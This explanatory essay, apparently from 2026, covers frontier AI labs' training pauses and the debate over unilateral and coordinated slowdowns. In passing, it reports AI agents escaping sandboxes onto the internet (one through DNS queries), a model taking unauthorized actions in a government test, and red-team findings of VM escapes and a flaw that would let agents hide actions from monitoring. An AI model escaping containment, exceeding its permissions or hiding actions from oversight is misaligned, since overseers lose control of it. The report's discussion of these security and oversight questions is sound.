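| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Some training of unreleased models | Two security incidents reported in late July |
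| OpenAI | At most 11 days, ending October 1 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got onto the internet |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model | No particular incident |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) was still on hold in mid-August, and that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also paused access to a misbehaving internal model and then restored it under closer monitoring, according to a company statement quoted on the blog thezvi.

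Astra tested OpenAI's written policy more directly. On August 7 the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its April 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter security rules, let the Astra work that met them continue, and kept much of the rest paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 decision. It may have kept its promise, but outsiders can hardly tell, because it was setting the standard for safe development while continuing some of that development.

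Anthropic disclosed its own pause at about the same time. One of the incidents behind it involved Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. This sacrifice is more convincing than a statement of concern, because those engineers could have been improving products that Anthropic sells. The reassignment began months before the July incidents, though after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

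Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Neither company had announced in advance what would make it stop and what it would have to show before starting again.

### Four leaders agree in nine hours

In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, both companies were also asking the industry for restraint.

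On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models without halting development. He argued for this because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

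He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but their access alone does not slow development.

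*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Dario Amodei's essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). That evening Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

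Altman's promise was the most specific of the three, and Hassabis did not commit Google to anything. Musk's support is weak evidence of what xAI would do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for six months, and he founded xAI the same year. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that a coordinated slowdown had little precedent in the industry and that it was unclear how far the labs would go.

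David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call to slow down was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the leading companies. He ignored the reasons one company might need others to slow down too, but his dare was a fair test of whether either lab would give up anything on its own.

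### OpenAI's 11 days

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet again. While practicing a search task on a stored copy of the web, it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since it tightened security in August, and that the new controls had evidently not been enough.

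OpenAI stopped the training run in which the September 20 incident happened. According to its incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on September 25, and training resumed on October 1. The 11-day figure is counted from the incident, so the wider pause must have been somewhat shorter.

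OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defenses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's own account from October 23, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming training. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

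Labs kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about six weeks after training resumed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced a pretraining delay at Anthropic on November 30. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he presented the delay as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said no particular incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

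In the forecasts discussed earlier, the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, and Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait after each new frontier model postpones it somewhat longer. Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as "first steps" but rejected a full pause.

Lotz reported that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They suggested that the limits should change over time.

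### Costly or convenient?

Economists call an action a costly signal if a company that didn't mean what it said would be unwilling to take it. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to care about safety or only about its image. If a sincere lab would delay training 90% of the time and an image-conscious lab would do so 60% of the time, seeing a delay raises the chance that the lab is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If the delay were so expensive that an image-conscious lab would choose it just 10% of the time, the chance would rise to 90%.

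By pausing in the summer and in September, OpenAI gave up training time while competing with companies that might overtake it within months. It also used scarce computing power for monitoring. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But almost any company whose agents had broken into other people's computers would have stopped to repair its systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and further embarrassment.

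Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of sincerity because no incident forced it. The timing was also convenient, because Anthropic had just released new models and gone public, and the incoming Congress seemed likely to regulate AI more strictly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

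Six weeks also seems short given the pace of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all its research had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at that speed would produce about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

Both readings can be true. Leaders who sincerely fear AI may choose the precautions that require the least sacrifice, and a company may find that caution helps it recruit staff and avoid harsher laws. The record is good evidence that both labs will pause to fix a particular failure, but much weaker evidence that either would give up its competitive position. Anthropic declined to promise that it would do so when it changed its policy in February.

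### What would show that a lab means it?

Anthropic's decision in January will be informative, particularly if a competitor releases a better model before then. If Anthropic extends the delay while losing customers, concern for its image will not explain the delay well. If it resumes on schedule, the safety work may have gone well, or the company may have become impatient. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic had written down beforehand what it needed to achieve and its evaluators could report whether it had done so.

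Evaluators could also measure how a lab uses its idle chips and staff during a pause. A lab gives up progress if it moves them to safety research, but mostly just changes the order of its work if it moves them to other projects that make models more capable. Internal plans from before the announcement would also help, because a company might present a delay as a safety measure when its new data center wasn't ready anyway. Nothing public suggests that this happened at Anthropic or OpenAI, but neither has published its earlier schedule.

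The most persuasive evidence would be a lab holding back a profitable model while it was clearly ahead, with no recent scandal or legal order. Anthropic came fairly close when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, but its employees kept using it to build the next models. A lab could also restore the kind of promise Anthropic made in 2023 and let someone outside the company decide when it applied.

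### Has any lab slowed down to protect jobs?

No frontier lab is known to have delayed a model because it would put people out of work. OpenAI paused over concerns about security and loss of control, and Anthropic over security and alignment. In September Amodei listed "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but it was not one of the two developments that had convinced him to slow down.

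The labs' safety policies would not require such a delay either. They set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation. None of the main policies has a threshold for lost jobs. Anthropic has named unemployment rates at which it thinks the government should act. At 5% or 10%, its proposals call for public spending but don't commit the company to train more slowly.

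A lab could fairly say that its own delay would be a clumsy way to protect workers. Engineers can repair a faulty sandbox during a pause, but extra weeks help workers only if they use the time to find other work or governments use it to prepare. Layoffs are also harder than a break-in to trace to a particular model. But the labs wrote policies on biological weapons while still very unsure how to measure that danger. They could likewise promise to delay products designed to replace whole occupations until some form of compensation was in place. So far, workers have gained extra time only as a side effect of precautions against other dangers.

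## Should one lab, or one employee, stop anyway?

The labs have paused for weeks at a time, mostly to fix something, but none has stopped competing. Some critics think a company that fears its own product should stop even if its rivals don't, and that its worried employees should quit. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and would like a worldwide pause, thinks this would make things worse. His post *Against SURA* started a dispute that ran through November 2026.

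SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which covers companies, employees and countries. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its worried employees should quit, whether they work on making models safer or more capable. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI even if others won't. Alexander objects that people who demand this have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

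### The case against stopping alone

Alexander's first choice is a pause that governments agree on together, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He doubts that the worldwide pause will happen, and he thinks many of the futures that go well are ones in which careful companies stay ahead and use their lead for safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes this fallback. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it as four steps:

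1. The careful companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

If the careful companies stopped now, or their most worried staff left, nobody would be there to carry out these steps. Alexander therefore thinks the campaign sacrifices the fallback to improve the odds of a worldwide pause, and he doubts that it even improves those odds. His earlier dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, may explain the doubt. In it, one speaker keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, and the other keeps mistaking this for a proposal that America pause alone. Loud demands for a unilateral stop would make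 that confusion worse.

Some made-up numbers show what his argument depends on. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival, while a race led by careful companies would give it 70%. The overall chance of survival is

10% × 95% + 90% × 70% = 72.5%

If a campaign for lone stops doubled the chance of a worldwide pause but cut the odds in the race to 60%, the total would fall to 67%, and Alexander would be right. If it cut those odds only to 68%, the total would rise to 73.4%. People who think the odds in the race are poor have even less to lose. For someone who puts them at 20%, a campaign that lowered them to 17% would raise the total from 27.5% to 32.6%.

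Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause will probably fail and that many good outcomes would then depend on the companies, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a few more resignations, or one more company holding back, would damage that fallback much. He thinks extreme versions of the campaign could, while reasonable ones would probably help, though he admits he can't be sure.

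He also starts from a different default, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. This puts the burden of proof on the lab. As the earlier discussion of complicity suggests, better odds under a careful leader are not a good enough reason for people who think it is simply wrong to impose such a risk, so Alexander's argument can persuade only those willing to compare the odds.

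Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander for economic reasons. Monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, a careful lab could pause for a few months now and still have years to regain its lead before the lead mattered. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

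### How much lead is there to spend?

The fallback works only if the careful companies have a useful lead when they need it. CA23, the critic, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. But Alexander is counting on several companies together, so what matters is their lead over the companies he would not trust. In May 2026, a commenter on an online proposal for a researchers' pledge estimated that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek were two to five months behind.

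At the rate used in earlier examples, five months of safety work would lower a 15% risk by only about 0.6 percentage points, or by about 5.3 points if AI made the research ten times faster. So Alexander's plan depends on AI speeding up safety research enormously just before AI becomes too dangerous to use. That could happen, but a lab that relied on it would be trusting help from systems it had not yet shown to be safe.

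It also requires OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree on a pause when each has the most to gain from continuing. Alexander accepts that they might not agree. Practice might make it easier, which is one reason to try a pause now.

### "We are the good guys"

Buterin grants that the plan makes perfect sense to its proponents, but objects that it makes equal sense to everyone else. He compares it with a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds that, despite their very different tones, both amount to the same instruction: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. A Chinese lab or Elon Musk could follow that instruction just as sincerely.

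Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's earlier essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from ones that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate. Buterin thinks racing to build superintelligence is a weapon of the first kind, since a careless lab can buy chips as easily as a careful one. He would prefer rules that make the world better when everyone follows them. He says he has only medium confidence in all this.

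A rule that every side can adopt isn't necessarily a bad one. Every country claims a right to defend itself, and most people think some of those claims are justified. But self-defense doesn't normally justify endangering every bystander, and a third party can often tell who attacked first. The labs have no such third party, and each company judges for itself whether it is careful. Alexander's plan would be more convincing if people with no stake in the result chose which companies should lead. Giving outside evaluators full access is closer to the kind of weapon he used to recommend, because their reports help a lab only if its safeguards are good.

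### Ukraine or a second militia?

Alexander replied to Buterin with four analogies. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through an election. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

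Ben Pace, who helps run the web forum LessWrong, quotes this reply and answers it with analogies. In one, from *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he imagines Mexican drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the government. A second group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest its members too.

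| Analogy | What it gets right about AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine at war (Alexander) | If one side stops, the other may win and do worse | Ukraine is defending people who elected its government, and its weapons do not threaten to kill everyone |
| Nuclear disarmament (Alexander) | A weapon can endanger all of humanity, and countries want to disarm together | A bomb can deter an enemy without being used, but a lab's lead does not prevent a rival's accident |
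| An election (Alexander) | People sometimes have to pick the less bad option | Somebody must win an election, whereas it is possible that nobody builds superintelligence soon |
| A second militia (Pace) | A private group claims power over people who never chose it, and cites a worse group as its reason | It assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups |
| A safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are "more upstanding" than a rival's (Pace) | Employees joined for one purpose and now serve another | A doomsday device has no benefits, and better safety might make AI survivable |

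Alexander and Pace are answering different questions. In most of Alexander's cases, no authority can stop the worse competitor, and he asks what the less bad one should do. Pace assumes that an authority can, since in his story the government has already dealt with the cartels, and he asks how everyone else should treat the less bad competitor.

Both could be right. A government able to regulate all the labs has no reason to exempt the one with the best intentions, and the public doesn't owe that lab gratitude for joining the race. Until a government regulates them all, a lab that stops still has to account for rivals that continue. But the comparison with Ukraine is too favorable to the labs, because they chose to enter the race, whereas Ukraine was invaded. Their own product is also part of what threatens the people they say they are protecting.

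### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, a nonprofit research group. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he says Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause, in which a company stops for good and sends its staff home. Irving defends a conditional pause, which a lab starts alone and continues only if others join.

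*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes a similar pause of three months that outsiders could verify. With that time limit added, Irving's plan might work like this:

1. The lab announces that it has stopped research on making models more capable. It can stop only its large training runs, or small experiments as well.
2. It defines the pause itself, to fit its own teams and projects, and invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition later.
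3. It moves the affected staff to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and to improving products built on existing models.
4. It states in advance what would count as others following. For example, at least two of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI might have to stop their large training runs within three months and let evaluators check.
5. If they do, the pause continues while the labs agree on common terms. If they don't, the lab starts training again.

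What the lab pauses in the first step matters a great deal, because delaying one large training run hardly slows AI if other research continues. A pause that also stopped small experiments would set the lab back much more and be a clearer signal, but it would be harder to verify, since a small experiment can look like ordinary product work.

Irving argues that promising to stop once rivals do is no easier for a company than simply stopping. The promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would react, which he says companies tend not to do. A lab that simply stops doesn't have to work out what its rivals will do first. His own plan still requires the lab to judge at the end whether rivals have really joined, since one that was between training runs anyway could claim to have done so. But a mistake then does less harm if the lab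 has already set a date for starting again.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* predicts that a pause would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have both said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". It cites the effect of withholding Claude Mythos. After that decision, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute. Her call shows that governments notice when a company holds something back, but it doesn't show that a rival would give up a training run.

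A commenter replied that a company can pause alone only once, and that doing so is very unlikely to set off a global pause. Irving's version partly answers this, because the company can resume work. But a second pause would lack the surprise of the first, and rivals who hadn't joined the first would expect to stay out again.

### What a failed pause would cost

Anthropic has enough cash and sales to survive a pause of a few months, and Irving thinks the world has barely begun to use existing models. He called this a "product overhang" in a June interview with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, and said that people would keep finding better uses for current models even if training stopped for ten years. That is reassuring if the whole industry pauses, but a company pausing alone would have to worry that its customers could get a better model elsewhere.

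If Anthropic's sales stayed at $16.8 billion for a quarter instead of growing by 45%, it would forgo about $7.6 billion in sales, equal to 6% of the cash it held in October. It might also lose staff and customers for good, which is harder to estimate.

A failed pause could also make the world less safe if the lab really is more careful than its rivals. In the earlier example, a careful lab has a one-in-three chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it wins, 30% if a rival does, and 25% overall. The overall risk falls if others follow the pause and everyone gains extra time for safety work, but it rises if nobody follows and the lab loses ground. The last column below shows how likely others must be to follow for these two effects to cancel out.

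| If nobody follows, the lab's chance of being first falls to | If others follow, everyone gains | Rise in risk if it fails | Fall in risk if it works | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 1 year | 1.25 points | 2.5 points | 33% |
| One in five | 1 year | 2 points | 2.5 points | 44% |
| One in four | 3 years | 1.25 points | 6.8 points | 16% |

If a lab is no safer than its rivals, falling behind them adds no risk, so any chance that others will follow is enough to justify stopping. The table also leaves out anything the lab's staff discover during three months of concentrated safety work, which the lab could publish even if no other lab stopped.

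Nobody knows the real chance. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the other labs' leaders endorsed it within a day. That makes a one-in-three chance seem possible, but they were agreeing to a joint slowdown that had not begun. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people, mostly lab chiefs and heads of government, could slow AI development if they all agreed to. He added that the chiefs "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

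Anthropic's delay from November to January resembles parts of this plan. The company set its own terms, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. But its other research continued, and it will resume based on its own progress rather than on whether anyone joins. The delay therefore hasn't tested whether a lone pause would lead others to pause. Lifland wants something closer to Irving's plan, but for a country. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

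### A resignation with 150 million views

Employees can stop without waiting for their company. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on making models more capable through pretraining. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he feared recursive self-improvement most. He also urged other employees to rethink their work.

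His absence will hardly slow Anthropic down. If a lab has 1,000 equally able researchers, the equation used earlier for progress in AI software implies that it loses about five hours of progress a year when one leaves, and less once it hires a replacement. If resigning does much good, it must be through its effect on other people.

Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about the danger. People took him seriously partly because he had given something up. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. Skeptics often say that warnings of doom are a way to make AI companies look powerful and valuable, but he no longer had a reason to do that.

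Another reason was that a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger wrote the next day that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He said the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

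Mowshowitz considers it obvious that public resignations work. They can attract attention, but most attract far less than this. In February Mrinank Sharma left a senior safety job at Anthropic because he could not reconcile the work with his values, warning that "the world is in peril" (Müller, 2026, *The world is in peril*). Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the frontier labs since 2023. In one of the others, a July letter, more than 1,100 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the U.S. government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, which they could do without giving up their jobs.

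It is harder to show that Coxon changed what the labs did. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation, but he gave other reasons, and he had probably already started an essay of that length. An employee who resigns has a small chance of having a large effect, and may well go almost unnoticed.

### Reasons to stay

Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and his remarks suggest a justification: if nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence, somebody has to look for one, and the company is at least trying. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that he also considers current models low-risk. On that view, the worst danger comes from future systems and researchers still have time to prepare for them, but the company would be using that time to build those systems.

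The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller defense in November 2025, when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help shape Claude's character. He wrote that the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for the risk. He joined because he thought he could do good in that particular job, which he treated as a separate question from whether Anthropic does good overall. That distinction is sound, since a doctor can do good in a badly run prison. But it is less comfortable when the prison uses its doctors as evidence that it is well run, and Anthropic benefits from employing people known for worrying about AI.

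Carlsmith has continued to argue for holding AI back. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he speaks only for himself and treats "capability restraint", the ability to steer or limit AI development when safety requires it, as one of three things humanity needs to develop AI safely. He is pessimistic about achieving it, though less so about domestic rules than international ones. So an employee can disagree in public without resigning, though a reader may wonder what Carlsmith would feel unable to write while working at a lab.

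Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the opposite advice on October 8, 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Irving had made a more limited version of the argument in June. He told Reed that labs already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government institute or a nonprofit. Governments also need technical advisers, and they sometimes listen only to other governments. He thinks researchers overrate how special their own projects are, since colleagues would pick up some of the work if they left. He also said it would probably be bad if all the safety researchers left together.

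### Are safety staff and capabilities staff in the same position?

The demand Alexander argues against applies to safety staff too. But the effect of resigning depends heavily on the job and on how easily the lab can fill it.

| | Easy to replace | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Works on making models more capable | Leaving barely slows the lab but may warn others | Leaving slows the lab |
| Works on making models safer | Leaving costs the lab little, and the person may do more good elsewhere | Leaving may make the lab's models more dangerous |

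A capabilities researcher can therefore use "someone else would do it" as an excuse to stay. For a safety researcher, the same claim is a reason to leave, because if it is true, the lab doesn't particularly need her and she is free to go where she would matter more. Only safety staff who are hard to replace can say that their leaving would directly make things worse.

Capabilities staff at a careful lab can defend their work with Alexander's argument that if the careful companies need a lead, somebody has to create it. This works only if the lab is considerably safer than its rivals and will use its lead for safety, and a person in that job has little control over either. She also adds to the danger now for a benefit that depends on her employer's later restraint. Coxon was in this position and no longer trusted either company he had worked for. Given how short the leads are, his choice seems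 the better default for people doing such work, if they can afford it.

The two kinds of work are hard to separate. Safety research has helped make chatbots worth selling, so a safety researcher can't assume from her job title that her work counts as safety. She could ask whether it would still be useful if the lab stopped making its models more powerful. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability would be, and so would better protection against theft. A technique that mainly lets the company release its next model sooner is harder to count as safety.

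Another drawback of resigning is that it leaves fewer worried people at the lab. Irving suspects that optimism about alignment concentrates inside the labs through "evaporative cooling", in which the least convinced leave and the remaining group grows more confident. If every worried employee followed Bengio's advice, nobody would be left to object when a lab considered releasing a dangerous system. William Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI obtained a promise about "Critical" models because they were there to argue. But Saunders later resigned too, and staying in order to object helps only if employees are willing to do it.

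### Stopping together

An employee who quits alone gives up a job and changes little, so researchers might do better to act together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, proposes a pledge. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab also sign. Signers could take leave, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work. A website would keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, and would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies.

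The design removes the worst fear, which is being the only one to stop. Even if it never took effect, it would be a stronger statement than an open letter, because each signer would be agreeing to a personal sacrifice. It could also slow a lab substantially. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers stopped for a year, the same equation implies that the lab would make about 5.6% less progress, or three weeks' worth. If half of them stopped, it would make about a third less.

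The pledge faces serious difficulties. The organizers would have to verify that signers really worked at the labs without alerting their employers. Many researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and someone on an H-1B work visa has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Chinese researchers could face worse than dismissal. The list of labs includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Meta, and the staff of any one lab could block the pledge by not signing. Dropping the most reluctant labs would make the pledge easier to trigger, but would revive the fear that rivals would carry on.

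A commenter also objected that progress may come to depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that the labs still needed their researchers, but that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

Workers outside the labs might also stop AI. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that mass job losses could unite labor movements around the world behind a ban on frontier AI research. They offer this as an alternative to waiting for an AI accident to frighten people into action. Companies can dismiss an accident as a technical fault they have fixed, but they could hardly do the same with millions of layoffs. Unions also have long experience of organizing and far more members than any AI safety group.

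Sterri and Skjelbred think the job losses would have to come quickly. If jobs disappeared slowly, people would blame themselves for not retraining, and governments could calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that people who fear AI might do best, in the short run, to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it less dubious than allowing accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

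That defense is weak. Someone who opposes income support so that laid-off workers will be angrier is using those workers, whereas an employer who automates to cut costs is not trying to make them suffer. The defense would also give lab employees a perverse excuse, since anyone automating office work could claim to be hastening a revolt against automation. The plan might also fail. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, and that organizers would lose credibility if workers learned the organizers had welcomed the layoffs.

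Unions could campaign for a ban without hoping for layoffs or waiting for them. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that enough people would join until the threat was clear. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people who have already lost their jobs can't use one. The researchers who might sign the pledge also have limited time to act, because they are building systems meant to take over their own work.

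## Can the labs slow down together?

If the labs cannot agree to stop together, a lab that says it cannot stop alone has no better choice than to continue. Otherwise, its defense depends on how hard it has tried to reach an agreement, and those efforts are evidence of whether its leaders believe the defense themselves.

Many people who build AI say they want the option of slowing down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,386 signers who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that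 he would like the labs to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

Anthropic had gone a little further in June, when it wrote, "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is weaker than a promise, but a rival could test Anthropic's sincerity by proposing terms.

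### What would they agree to?

Pacing is easy to endorse because few people have said exactly what it means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will reach for a flawed version later. Amodei's September plan, which moves from evaluators inside each lab to coordination among democracies and then worldwide, is mostly about who should agree. Several designs could supply the missing terms:

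| Design | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their best models, including unreleased ones | Somebody has to decide when to start again |
| Waiting period | Wait before using a new model for AI research | Research continues with the previous model |
| Cap on computing power | Limit the share they spend on making models more capable | Auditors have to know what all the chips are doing |
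| Proof of safety | Persuade outside assessors that a model is safe before going further | Nobody knows how to prove this for a very capable model |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a fixed level | Nobody can measure that risk reliably |

A temporary pause is the simplest kind of slowdown to enforce. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, suggest that the government could enforce one by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They think the government could order some form of slowdown today with almost no preparation.

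Waiting periods are meant to slow recursive self-improvement. The law Amodei wants would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months. A long wait would also delay when a badly behaved model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

Larsen and Dean illustrate a cap with a lab that spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. Under the cap, capabilities research falls to 19%, while customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. The lab would then progress about 42% more slowly if it kept all its researchers, according to the equation used earlier for progress in AI software. The slowdown could be larger, because AI models now do part of the researchers' work and need chips to do it.

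Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks caps would work better. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares waiting for a model to look dangerous with driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company could also cause harm without using a dangerous model if thieves stole its research methods. Westover expects assessors under commercial pressure to let dangerous models through, because nobody can yet make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe.

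A cap takes effect immediately and doesn't require anyone to judge a particular model, which is a strong advantage while the science of testing is so poor. But it slows harmless research as much as dangerous research. Lifland and colleagues themselves consider a risk ceiling the best system in theory, though their example limit, a 1% existential risk per month, would allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

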